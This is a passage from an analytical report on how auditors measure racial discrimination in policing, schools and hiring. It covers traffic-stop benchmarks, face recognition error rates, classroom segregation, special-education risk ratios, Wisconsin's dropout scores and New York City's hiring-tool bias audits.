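Residents are usually the easiest group to count, but they are rarely the right comparison group for traffic stops. Some residents don't drive, many drivers commute from elsewhere, and someone who drives for a living passes far more patrol cars than someone who drives once a week. The error can go in either direction. If Black people were 35% of drivers in the same city, the ratio would be 0.86, and the comparison with residents would have suggested discrimination even though Black drivers were, if anything, less likely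 to be stopped than other drivers. The RIPA Board acknowledges that a stop's location may have no connection with where the person lives, and that it cannot tell from its data whether ten stops involved ten people or the same person each time.

Still, comparing stops with drivers rather than residents can miss disparities that come from where police choose to patrol. If they send most of their cars to a Black neighbourhood and then stop every tenth driver there, regardless of race, an auditor who uses the drivers passing those patrols as the benchmark will find a ratio of about 1. That ratio fairly describes what officers did at the roadside, but it leaves out the earlier decision at headquarters that produced the disparity. For residents who want to know how heavily policing falls on them, stops per resident may be the better figure, provided that the count covers only stops of residents.

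### Comparing day and night

Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) avoided the benchmark in *Testing for Racial Profiling in Traffic Stops From Behind a Veil of Darkness*. They reasoned that officers have more trouble seeing a driver's race at night, so if officers use race to choose whom to stop, the Black share of stops should be higher in daylight.

Grogger and Ridgeway compared stops in the early evening, when the same clock time is light in summer and dark in winter. Comparing noon with midnight would not work, because different people are on the road. Suppose that at around 7 p.m. Black drivers account for 30% of stops in daylight and 25% after dark. The odds that a stopped driver is Black are 30 / 70, or 0.43, in daylight and 25 / 75, or 0.33, in the dark. The daylight odds are 1.29 times the odds in the dark, which suggests profiling. This method does not require counting the Black drivers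 on the road.

In Oakland, California, Grogger and Ridgeway found little evidence of profiling by this test. Pierson and colleagues (2020) later applied it much more widely in *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops across the United States*, which drew on nearly 100 million stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of stops after sunset, as one would expect if officers had been using race in daylight.

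The test is fairly robust to errors in recorded race, as long as the error rates are the same by day and by night. If officers record a fifth of Black drivers as White in both conditions, the recorded Black shares in the example fall to 24% and 20%, and the odds ratio falls only from 1.29 to 1.26.

The test has other weaknesses. Street lighting lets officers see some drivers at night, which shrinks the difference between daylight and darkness. Officers can also target a particular district or a type of car associated with Black drivers at any hour. Kalinowski, Ross and Ross point out in *Endogenous Driving Behavior in Tests of Racial Profiling* that Black drivers who expect unfair treatment may drive more slowly in daylight, when officers can see them. Police would then stop fewer of them by day, and the test could miss discrimination. A positive result is therefore stronger evidence than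 a negative one, although seasonal changes in who drives at 7 p.m. could bias the result in either direction.

### The people police did not stop

Many studies avoid the benchmark problem differently. They look only at what happens after a stop, so they don't need census figures. In California in 2024, for example, officers searched or frisked 19.0% of the stopped people they perceived as Black and 10.6% of those they perceived as White.

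Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) showed in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* that an analysis of police records can miss discrimination in how officers treat the people they investigate. The records leave out everyone whom officers saw and decided not to investigate. If officers discriminate in that first decision, the Black and White people in the records are not comparable.

Suppose officers observe 1,000 White and 1,000 Black people. In each group, 100 people behave in a way that would make any officer stop them, and the officers stop them all. They stop another 100 Black people over trivial matters that they ignore in White people.

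| | White people stopped | Force used | Black people stopped | Force used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious reason | 100 | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Trivial reason | 0 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| All stops | 100 | 20 (20%) | 200 | 40 (20%) |

Officers used force on twice as many Black people as White people, and when the reason for the stop was serious, they used it 50% more often on Black people. An auditor who has only the bottom row sees equal treatment because the trivial stops, which rarely turned violent, lower the Black average.

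Knox and colleagues still used police records, working out the range of estimates consistent with them under an assumption about how biased the initial stops were. The assumption is expressed as a number, ρ, the share of Black people in the records whom officers would not have stopped had they been White. In the example, ρ would be 0.5. It cannot be calculated from the stop records, so it has to come from a separate analysis. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo explain in *Corrigendum*, a later correction to their estimates of bias in police use of force, that the original article used a ρ of 0.32 for Black civilians.

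In the main reply, *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2022) argued that an auditor can often measure discrimination at a later stage even if an earlier one was biased. For example, a prosecutor deciding whether to charge an arrested person works largely from the case file. If the auditor has the same file and compares cases that look alike in it, the comparison can be valid even if an arrest was unfair.

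The table shows that this works for the serious stops, which an auditor who knows the reason for each stop can compare to find the gap of 30% against 20%. It doesn't work for the trivial stops, because officers stopped no White people for those reasons. The auditor also has to trust the reason the officer recorded. The dispute is therefore partly about how much an auditor knows and partly about which question to answer. Gaebler and colleagues are right that discrimination among comparable arrested people is worth measuring on its own, but it is smaller than the total harm from discriminatory policing, which concerned Knox and colleagues.

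Better records can narrow the disagreement. New York City's How Many Stops Act requires officers to record low-level questioning as well as formal stops, and the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data* examines the resulting data. These records cover more encounters but still omit people whom officers noticed and chose not to approach.

Location data can show who was speeding whether or not police stopped them. Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding*, used the recorded speeds of Lyft drivers in Florida. Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a speeding ticket than White drivers travelling at the same speed. Ride-hailing drivers are an unusual group, and most police departments will never have such data, but this study comes about as close as any has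 to a benchmark of people driving at the same speed on the same roads.

### What a camera can see

Police also use face recognition software, which compares a photograph of an unknown person with a database of known faces. The RIPA Board lists it among technologies that vendors and others have presented as a way to reduce racial disparities in policing but that may make them worse.

Hanna and colleagues note that observed race and phenotype are more or less the same for a face recognition system, because the software receives only pixels. It has no access to a driver's accent, surname or self-identified race, so auditors have good reason to sort test images by visible features.

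*Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, established this approach. They considered racial labels too unstable for the purpose and used skin tone instead. They collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three northern European countries, and rated each face on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use to describe how skin reacts to the sun. They then ran the photographs through three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender. The highest error rate among the programs was 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

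These programs classified gender and did not identify anyone, so the results don't directly measure false matches in a police search. Matching errors also followed a different pattern. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested many matching algorithms in 2019 and found that false matches were often most common among people from East and West Africa and from East Asia. Skin tone can't explain the East Asian result, since many East Asian people have light skin. Several algorithms from Chinese developers did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters. For part of this work, the testers used country of birth as a stand-in for race, which was adequate for finding the East Asian problem that an audit by skin tone alone could have missed.

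Large differences persisted in systems that police were using in 2025. In December of that year the Home Office published tests by Britain's National Physical Laboratory of the algorithm that police used to search the Police National Database. The testers searched for people who were not in the database, so that any match had to be wrong. At one of the lower settings for how similar two faces had to be, the results were as follows:

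| People searched for | Searches that returned a false match |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A stricter setting reduces false matches but misses more true ones. The Home Office said it had bought a replacement algorithm that showed no statistically significant bias in independent tests. The old algorithm's false match rate for Black women was about 25 times its rate for Black men, a gap that a single racial category can hide. A difference in skin tone between the sexes is unlikely to explain much of that gap.

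Skin tone is also hard to measure. In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) compared skin lightness estimated from photographs with readings from an instrument held against the skin. Different photographs of the same person gave very different estimates unless the researchers controlled the camera, background and lighting. The Fitzpatrick categories, assigned by the standard medical questionnaire, predicted measured skin tone poorly. A rating from a photograph may still be useful for studying how software handles dark images, but it is weaker evidence of the person's skin tone.

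Skin tone is not the same as race. An employer may treat a Tamil engineer and a Nigerian engineer quite differently even if their skin tone is identical, and two Black sisters can differ by several shades. Auditors can often test a camera without using racial categories, but they need those categories to audit how police use it. Race may influence whom police arrest, which determines whose faces are in the database, and it may also influence whether an officer acts on a match.

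### Skin tone within one racial group

People of the same race differ in skin tone, so researchers can test whether courts treat those with lighter skin differently. *The impact of light skin on prison time for black female offenders* (Viglione, Hannon and DeFina, 2011) examined the sentences of 12,158 Black women imprisoned in North Carolina between 1995 and 2009. Prison staff had recorded which women had light skin. After the researchers controlled for factors such as prior record and type of crime, the women recorded as having light skin had sentences about 12% shorter than the others.

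Burch (2015), in *Skin Color and the Criminal Justice System*, compared Black and White men convicted of a first felony in Georgia. On average, the Black men's sentences were 4.25% longer, after controls for the type of crime and other legal factors. Medium- and dark-skinned Black men received sentences about 4.8% longer than White men's, while light-skinned Black men's sentences were not significantly different from White men's. An auditor with data on race but not skin tone would have reported only the 4.25% average, which is correct but does not show which Black men received the longer sentences.

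Burch's data give little support to the idea that skin tone stands in for class. Lighter-skinned Black Americans have on average had more education and income, but controlling for socioeconomic status slightly widened the gap for darker-skinned men, to 5.5%. In the North Carolina study, prison staff judged the women's skin tone after sentencing and may have known what each woman had done. If a serious conviction made a woman look darker to them, some of the association would reflect the conviction's effect on the skin tone rating rather than skin tone's effect on the sentence.

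In *Looking Deathworthy*, Eberhardt and colleagues (2006) showed photographs of Black men to raters who did not know the men were convicted murderers. The raters judged how stereotypically Black each face was, and could use features such as the nose, lips and hair as well as skin tone. Among 44 Black men in Philadelphia convicted of killing White victims, juries had sentenced 24% of the less stereotypical half to death and 58% of the more stereotypical half. Where the victim was Black, the ratings made almost no difference. The sample of White-victim cases is small, but a dataset that recorded race only as a category would not reveal the difference in sentencing, because it would list all 44 defendants as Black.

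## Schools: classroom separation, discipline and dropout prediction

In a hypothetical school district, every high school has the same racial mix, so the dissimilarity index between schools is 0. One school has 500 White and 500 Black pupils. Its honours classes hold 180 White pupils and 20 Black pupils, and everyone else takes standard classes. The index between the two types of class is 0.32, so 160 Black pupils would have to move into honours classes for both groups to be split between honours and standard classes in the same proportions.

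A map of the district can't show this, but the same formula can, because it works on class lists as well as on addresses.

### Segregation inside schools

In *School Segregation at the Classroom Level in a Southern 'New Destination' State* (2021), Clotfelter, Ladd and colleagues measured racial segregation in North Carolina's English and maths classes in grades 4, 7 and 10 over three school years. They compared the racial mix of each classroom with that of all public school pupils in the county, then split each county's total segregation into segregation between schools and segregation between classrooms of the same school.

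Segregation within schools made up as much as 40% of all racial segregation in North Carolina's schools, according to Education Week (2020). It mattered most for older pupils. In 2013 the state's high schools looked more integrated than its elementary schools, but Storyboard Memphis' *Racially integrated high schools often conceal segregated classes, new study shows* notes that measured segregation in high schools rose sharply when the researchers compared classrooms. In Orange County, 46% of Black pupils would have had to change school or class to racially balance tenth-grade maths classes, according to The American Prospect (2021).

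Segregation within schools tended to be smaller where segregation between schools was large, and vice versa. This may be partly arithmetic, since a school with hardly any White pupils has few to separate from other pupils. But a district could also redraw its school boundaries and report less segregation between schools while still teaching Black and White pupils in different classrooms. Clotfelter and colleagues are therefore wary of praising assignment policies that even out schools but leave large disparities within them. They also found that White pupils were more separated from Hispanic pupils than from Black pupils, particularly within schools.

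Chance alone can produce some racial separation between classrooms. Gagne (2021), in *Classroom Segregation Without Tracking*, found about as much racial segregation between classrooms in Brazil as in North Carolina's high schools, although Brazilian schools do not sort pupils into classes by ability (tracking). The Brazilian pattern was consistent with random assignment. The North Carolina figure Gagne cites for comparison is a White–Black dissimilarity index of 0.20 among tenth-graders.

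Small classes can differ in racial makeup by chance alone. If the invented school assigned its 1,000 pupils at random to 40 classes of 25, the index across those classes would average about 0.16. If it filled its 200 honours places at random, the index between honours and standard classes would average only about 0.02. Chance could therefore explain most of an index of 0.20 between individual classes, but not most of an index of 0.32 between honours and standard classes. An auditor should either calculate the index that chance would produce or compare course levels instead of single classrooms.

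White pupils in North Carolina were more likely to take advanced classes, and the gap was larger than chance would explain. Grades account for some of it, but placement also depends on informal dealings among staff, parents and pupils. *The presence of White students and the emergence of Black-White within-school inequalities* (2023) cites evidence that pupils with similar academic backgrounds can end up at different levels. *Racial Academic Segregation*, a 2026 conference paper, measures a possible consequence in 36 high schools in one urban district. It compares the achievement of the classmates whom the average Black, White and Hispanic pupil meets during the day.

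Class lists usually take a pupil's race from an enrolment form that a parent filled in. The form is a reasonable basis for measuring racial separation between classrooms, but it is less suitable for testing whether a counsellor steers Black pupils away from honours maths, because the counsellor has talked to the pupil and may never have seen the form.

### The risk ratio in special education law

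Since 2016, federal regulations have required every state to carry out a kind of racial audit of its school districts, using a common method. The Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) requires states to look each year for *significant disproportionality* in how often districts identify pupils of each racial group as disabled, place them in restrictive settings, and discipline those with disabilities. A state that finds it must take action, as Education Law Center's *IDEA Racial Disproportionality* (2026) explains.

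The main measure is the *risk ratio*, the rate for one racial group divided by the rate for all other pupils. If a district suspends 60 of its 400 Black pupils with disabilities and 60 of its 1,200 other pupils with disabilities, the rates are 15% and 5%, and the risk ratio is 3.

"All other pupils" can be a misleading comparison group. For example, the 1,200 others might be 1,000 White pupils and 200 Native American pupils, with the district suspending 30 from each group. The White rate would be only 3%, so Black pupils would be five times as likely as White pupils to be suspended. But the 15% Native American rate raises the rate for all other pupils to 5%, which lowers the Black risk ratio to 3.

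America First Policy Institute's *Getting DEI out of IDEA*, which opposes the rule as a racial quota, counts 98 calculations for each district, one for each of 14 outcomes in each of seven racial groups. It quotes thresholds that the Education Department suggested in 2016: 1.87 for all disciplinary removals, 2.03 for speech and language impairments and 2.48 for intellectual disabilities. States may set their own thresholds if the department considers them reasonable. The hypothetical district would exceed the suggested threshold for discipline, but a state with a threshold of 3.5 would not flag it.

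A flagged district must reserve 15% of its main federal special education grant for programmes to remedy the disparity, K-12 Dive reports. States flagged roughly 5% of districts in 2020–21, according to the Council for Exceptional Children.

States also set minimum group sizes, below which they do not calculate an ordinary risk ratio. Without these minimums, a district with only 20 Black pupils with disabilities could reach a ratio of 3 by suspending three of them, and one fewer suspension would lower it to 2. But small groups then drop out of the audit, even if the district treats them badly. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of warning systems that outside vendors run for colleges, instead reported results for every group and advised caution about those with fewer than 100 students.

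A high ratio does not show which decision produced it. Education Law Center's *Federal Oversight of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (2026) traces disproportionality to discretionary decisions about referral, evaluation, placement and discipline. Each row below ends with the same suspensions as before and a ratio of 3.

| | Black pupils referred to the office | Others referred | Share of referred Black pupils suspended | Share of referred others suspended |
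|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity in the classroom | 120 of 400 (30%) | 120 of 1,200 (10%) | 50% | 50% |
| Disparity in the office | 120 of 400 (30%) | 360 of 1,200 (30%) | 50% | 17% |

In the first row, teachers refer Black pupils three times as often as other pupils, and the principal then suspends referred pupils at the same rate regardless of race. In the second, teachers refer all groups at the same rate, but the principal suspends Black pupils three times as often. An auditor needs the referral records to tell these districts apart, and would also need evidence about pupils' behaviour to show that either disparity was discriminatory.

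In August 2025 the Education Department proposed to stop collecting the states' disproportionality data, although Disability Scoop's *Ed Department Plans To Scale Back IDEA Data Collection* (2025) noted that states would still have to track it. A second notice followed in January 2026, and a group of states objected in a letter published by the California Attorney General (2026). The department says that it wants to reduce paperwork and is not rescinding the disproportionality rule. However, its 2026 regulatory agenda also lists a proposal to amend the rule, planned for August, without describing the changes.

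The reporting change would remove less information than it appears to, because since 2020 states have had to refile the form only when they change their thresholds or minimum sizes. The Advocacy Institute points out in *Proposed change to Annual State Application for IDEA Funds creates confusion* that many states leave that part of the application blank. But outside auditors need to know about those changes most of all, because if a state raised its threshold from 2 to 3.5, the number of flagged districts could fall sharply while suspensions stayed the same. At present, the public can review and comment on such changes before states submit their applications, according to Education Week's *A Small Change in Special Ed. Rules Could Affect Equity, Accountability* (2025).

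### Pupils with more than one category

Schools report race in seven groups under federal guidance from 2007. A pupil whose parent ticks "Hispanic" counts only as Hispanic, whatever else the parent ticks. Non-Hispanic pupils of more than one race all go into one group, "two or more races". Many pupils with a Black parent are therefore left out of the Black count and included among "all other pupils" in the risk ratio.

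Suppose that 100 of the invented district's 1,200 other pupils are Black and Hispanic, or Black and White. If the district suspended 15 of them, the same rate as for pupils in the Black column, counting them as Black gives 75 suspensions among 500 Black pupils and 45 among 1,100 others. The ratio rises from 3 to 3.7. If the district suspended five of them, the ratio falls to 2.6. The official ratio is 3 in both cases, so the effect of the categories depends on how teachers treat these 100 pupils, whom the file does not list as Black.

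If Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident, had gone to school in this district, the form would have recorded her as Hispanic. If a teacher saw her as Black and sent her to the office more readily for that reason, her suspension would have raised the comparison group's suspension rate and lowered the Black risk ratio.

Changing the wording of the question also changes which group some people are counted in. *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification* (2025) includes a survey of 955 adults who answered both the older pair of questions and the single question that OMB adopted in 2024. Of the 29 people whom one version put in a "mixed or other" group, the other version put seven in the White group and two in other groups. These numbers are small, but the corresponding groups in many school districts are also small, and a few pupils can determine whether a group is large enough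 to count.

### Wisconsin's dropout scores

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS), launched in 2012, was meant to influence schools' future decisions, whereas the special education rule is used to audit past ones. DEWS estimated each middle-grade pupil's probability of graduating from high school on time, expressed as a score between 0 and 1. Counsellors used the results mainly to decide which new ninth-graders to look at first.

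*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated the system with data on about 215,000 eighth-graders. The model used over 40 pieces of information, including test scores, attendance and suspensions. It included both the pupil's own race, recorded as exactly one of seven categories (White, Black, Hispanic, Asian, Native American, Pacific Islander, or two or more races), and the share of the pupil's school cohort that was not White.

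School staff could easily have missed this. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* said that the score used the pupil's school and "a combination of student demographic attributes" to compare each pupil with similar ones, but it did not mention race.

The state labelled pupils high risk if their score plus a margin of error, usually about 0.03, was below 0.785. It labelled them low risk if their score minus the margin was above 0.785, and moderate risk otherwise. About 11% of pupils were labelled high risk.

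| Label | Share who graduated on time |
|---|---|
| Low risk | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk | 83% |
| High risk | Under 70% |

The labels sorted pupils fairly well, but even in the high-risk group most pupils graduated. The scores were too pessimistic for nearly everyone, and more so for White pupils. About 80% of White pupils with scores of around 0.35 graduated, the same rate as for non-White pupils with scores of around 0.6. A counsellor who started with the lowest scores would therefore reach White pupils before non-White pupils at equal risk.

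Both scores are far below the cutoff, so these pupils would all have been labelled high risk, and the gap would have affected only their place in the queue. A gap nearer the cutoff could also change the label. Giving the model each pupil's race did not prevent the gap, although Perdomo and colleagues think newer training methods could help close it.

An audit of false positive rates could suggest the opposite bias. In the hypothetical case below, the tool flags 100 of 1,000 White pupils and 400 of 1,000 non-White pupils.

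| | White pupils | Non-White pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 400 |
| Flagged pupils who graduate | 80 (80%) | 280 (70%) |
| All pupils who graduate | 953 | 850 |
| Flagged share of those who graduate (false positive rate) | 8% | 33% |

The tool is harsher on White pupils in one sense, because the White pupils it flags are more likely to graduate than the non-White pupils it flags. But it wrongly flags a much larger share of non-White graduates, because more non-White pupils are at high risk. The COMPAS dispute arose from the same arithmetic, but a dropout flag is meant to bring help. If it brings tutoring, the 280 non-White graduates who were wrongly flagged may have benefited, and the main concern is the non-White pupils who waited behind White pupils at lower risk. If the flag leads teachers to expect less of a pupil, the false positive rate measures a real harm.

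### The score, the schools or the help

Perdomo and colleagues then asked how much the score needed data about individual pupils. They trained one model on all the available data and another only on data about the pupil's school and district, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes. The second model gave all pupils in the same school cohort the same score.

Of the 11% of pupils whom the full model ranked as most at risk, 61% graduated on time. Among the same share ranked by the school-only model, 68% did, so ignoring individual information made the targeting only slightly worse. An intervention that raised a pupil's chance of graduating by five percentage points could achieve that gain in either group. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that choosing pupils by school would have raised graduation rates about as much as choosing them by individual score. This assumes that the intervention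 works equally well for anyone who isn't already almost certain to graduate.

The school-only model did well because Wisconsin's districts are highly segregated by income and race. In 2019–20, more than 94% of White pupils graduated on time, compared with 75% of Black pupils. The state has more than 500 high schools, and five of them accounted for 10% of its dropouts. At those five schools, over two-thirds of pupils were Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualified for free or reduced-price lunches.

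Deleting the race column would not have removed race from such a model. Using only school and district data, the researchers wrongly guessed whether a pupil was White 17% of the time, compared with 25% for always guessing the larger group. This result also gives some support to measures based on segregation. In Wisconsin, an auditor can learn a great deal about a pupil's chances of graduating from where the pupil goes to school.

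Perdomo and colleagues found that pupils in the same Wisconsin school mostly had similar chances of graduating. This could be true even if Wisconsin separates pupils within schools as North Carolina does, because about 90% of Wisconsin's pupils graduate on time. A pupil in a standard class and one in an honours class can both graduate with very different preparation for college. Wisconsin also has a lot of segregation between schools, so if it follows North Carolina's pattern, it will have less within them.

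A school-only score could not distinguish the honours pupils from the rest in the invented school with 500 White and 500 Black pupils. It also misses pupils who struggle in successful schools. In the Wisconsin data, the school-only model left 10% of pupils out of the high-risk group even though the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating.

To find out whether the warnings helped, Perdomo and colleagues compared pupils just above and just below a cutoff. These pupils are almost alike except for their label, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would probably come from the label and whatever the school did in response.

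| Change of label | Estimated effect on graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |
| Moderate to high risk, non-White pupils only | +1.8 points | −7.0 to +10.7 |

An effect of 4.8 points would be large, about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, but the data are also compatible with no effect. The estimate for non-White pupils is lower but too imprecise to show that they benefited less.

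Of the three places where the inequality might lie, the separation of schools has the strongest evidence. The disparity in the scores is real, but correcting it would only change the order in which counsellors consider pupils, and it is unclear whether being considered helped anyone. The evaluation has the least information about the help itself. Its usage data show that about two-thirds of districts logged on to see the scores each year, but not which pupils then got a tutor or a meeting with a counsellor. A counsellor might act on the warning for one pupil and not for another with the same score. To test for that, an auditor would need a record of the help each pupil received and of how the counsellor perceived the pupil's race, since the seven racial categories came from district records, not from counsellors.

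The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on October 12, 2023, while it explored data tools better suited to schools' needs. It told districts to use their own data to prevent dropouts, which left hundreds of districts to choose their measures separately.

### Predicting success at college

Colleges use similar models to decide which students to support. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) trained several on a national survey that followed students from high school. The models predicted whether students who attended a four-year college would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of leaving high school.

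| Group | Graduates wrongly predicted to fail | Average predicted chance of success for students who did not graduate |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 39% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 32% |
| White | 12% | 61% |
| Asian | 6% | 68% |

The models were more likely to wrongly predict failure for Black and Hispanic students and success for White and Asian students. A college that used them for admissions could wrongly reject Black and Hispanic applicants. A college that used them to offer support would spend some of its money on Black and Hispanic students who would have graduated anyway and overlook White and Asian students who needed help. Adding fairness constraints during training cut the share of Hispanic graduates wrongly predicted to fail from 21% to about 2%, but no method removed the disparities for every group and measure.

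Neither Gándara and Anahideh nor Perdomo and colleagues repeated their analysis with another definition of race, but the college figures show how much the grouping can matter. The Wisconsin comparison put everyone not recorded as White into one group. If an auditor did the same with the college data, and half the graduates in the combined group were Asian, about 13% of that group's graduates would be wrongly predicted to fail. The White figure is 12%, so the audit would find hardly any disparity, although the error rates for Black and Hispanic graduates were 20% and 21%. Wisconsin's non-White group could hide similar differences, which someone could check using the seven categories in the state's data.

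Merging outcomes can have a similar effect. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026) used a dataset of students who had dropped out, were still enrolled or had graduated. When the researchers reduced these three outcomes to two, most fairness measures understated the gaps between groups. They tested this on gender and on whether students came from abroad, so the size of the effect for race is unknown.

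Some colleges may prefer to leave race out of their models for legal reasons. Sanchez (2025), in a study for the testing company ACT, found that doing so added no notable bias to predictions of first-year grades and might make them fairer. The study also recommends using ACT scores alongside high school grades, a recommendation in which ACT has a commercial interest. Even if the result holds elsewhere, a college that leaves race out of its model still needs to keep race data separately to check whether the model's errors differ by race.

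## Hiring: self-reported race, names on résumés and selection rates

An auditor can test an employer for racial discrimination by grouping real applicants by the race they ticked on a form and comparing the share of each group that the employer selected. Researchers can also send out matched fictitious applications, some under names typical of Black people and others under names typical of White people, and count the replies to each. The first test uses self-classified race, while the second uses the name as a *cue*, a signal from which a recruiter guesses the applicant's race, so the same employer can pass one test and fail the other.

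### The four-fifths rule

Auditors in the United States usually judge selection rates by the *four-fifths rule*. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. If a group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat the gap as evidence of disparate impact.

Suppose a firm selects 60 of 200 White applicants and 15 of 100 Black applicants. The selection rates are 30% and 15%, so the impact ratio is 0.5 and the firm fails.

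Now suppose 50 of the Black applicants left the race question blank and the firm selected five of them. The auditor sees 10 selections among the other 50, a rate of 20%, and the ratio rises to 0.67. The firm's decisions are the same, but the gap looks smaller because the Black applicants who withheld their race were selected less often than those who gave it. If the 50 blanks had included only three of the 15 successful Black applicants, the recorded Black selection rate would be 24% and the firm would pass with a ratio of exactly 0.8.

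An auditor can't tell from the file the race of applicants who left the question blank. If the five of them who were selected were White and the 45 who were rejected were Black, the ratio would be 0.33. If the races were reversed, Black applicants would have the higher selection rate and the firm would easily pass. The missing answers from only a sixth of the applicants could therefore decide whether the firm passes.

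The four-fifths rule is also unreliable for very small and very large employers. At a small employer, a single hire can decide the result, just as a single suspension can with the risk ratio in schools. A large company that selects 5,000 of 10,000 White applicants and 4,100 of 10,000 Black applicants passes with an impact ratio of 0.82, although a difference of 900 jobs is very unlikely to be due to chance. For this reason, the Guidelines also let agencies consider statistical significance. The impact ratio can also make a disparity look small when most applicants pass. A background check that clears 98% of White applicants and 90% of Black applicants has an impact ratio of 0.92, but it rejects Black applicants five times as often as White applicants.

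As with school suspensions, an overall ratio doesn't show which step in hiring produced the gap. The clues to an applicant's race also change from step to step. A recruiter reading résumés has only a name and a work history, while interviewers see and hear the applicant. The recruiter might think Daniela Reyes, the invented New Jersey resident, is Latina, and the interviewers might think she is Black, but the firm's form would list her as Hispanic at both steps.

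### How employers came to ask

Since 1966, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) has required large employers to report the race and sex of their workers each year on a form called the EEO-1. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2026), the agency says it at first told employers to judge race by looking and discouraged them from asking. Employers could put a worker in the minority group to which the person "appears to belong, or is regarded in the community as belonging". The EEOC began to prefer workers' own answers only in 2005, 45 years after the census made a similar change.

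Under the old instruction, employers recorded observed race, which had some merit for studying managers who discriminate on sight. But the employers, like the Texas troopers, had an interest in the result.

The categories also changed. The first form counted four minority groups and did not record anyone else's race. People with origins in Southeast Asia or the Indian subcontinent belonged to none of the four. In 1973 and 1974, the EEOC's instructions for local governments and schools classified them as White. If a school district refused to hire Vietnamese teachers in 1974, its report would have shown only slightly fewer White staff. In 1978, the EEOC's instructions for private employers put Southeast Asians in "Asian or Pacific Islander". The 1975 form for private employers called one group "Spanish Surnamed Americans", which came close to defining ethnicity by name.

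The EEO-1 counts workers, not applicants, so nobody can calculate a selection rate from it. If the firm in the first example reported its 60 White and 15 Black hires, the figures would be the same whether 100 Black people had applied, for an impact ratio of 0.5, or 50, for a ratio of 1.0.

### New York City's bias audits

Under New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, employers may not use certain automated tools to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has tested the tool's selection rates for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool.

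The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women. The race and ethnicity categories come from the EEO-1: Hispanic or Latino, White, Black, Asian, Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander, Native American or Alaska Native, and two or more races. The auditor may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 complies by publishing that number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

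City guidance does not let auditors infer race from names or addresses, which rules out methods such as BISG. Auditors instead exclude applicants of unknown race from the calculation and report how many there were. In the example with 50 blanks, the auditor would publish a ratio of 0.67 and note that the race of 50 applicants was unknown. This avoids errors from inferring race but does not correct for any differences between applicants who answered and those who chose not to.

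For tools that score candidates, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose a tool scores 100 White and 100 Black candidates, and 50 of each are above the median. The ratio of the Black share to the White share is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are White and 4 are Black, the ratio of interview rates is 0.25.

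Few employers have published audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers could not tell how many of the others had broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without a report may have no such tool, may have decided its tool falls outside the law, or may be ignoring the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors reviewing the same companies found at least 17 potential cases.

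### The dispute over disparate impact

Selection rates have mattered in American courts since *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs in which neither was significantly related to performance. Lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act also forbids unnecessary barriers that disproportionately exclude Black workers. Congress wrote this principle into the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. If that defence succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

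The federal government has largely stopped enforcing the doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. In an opinion of June 9, 2026, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected that nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will choose people by race to balance their numbers. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, where the city threw out the results of a promotion exam after White firefighters did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that this was racial discrimination.

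Defenders of disparate impact can reply that *Ricci* shows the law already forbids that kind of balancing unless an employer has strong evidence that it would otherwise be liable. The Office of Legal Counsel instead takes the case to show that employers feel pressure to do it even when they would probably win in court.

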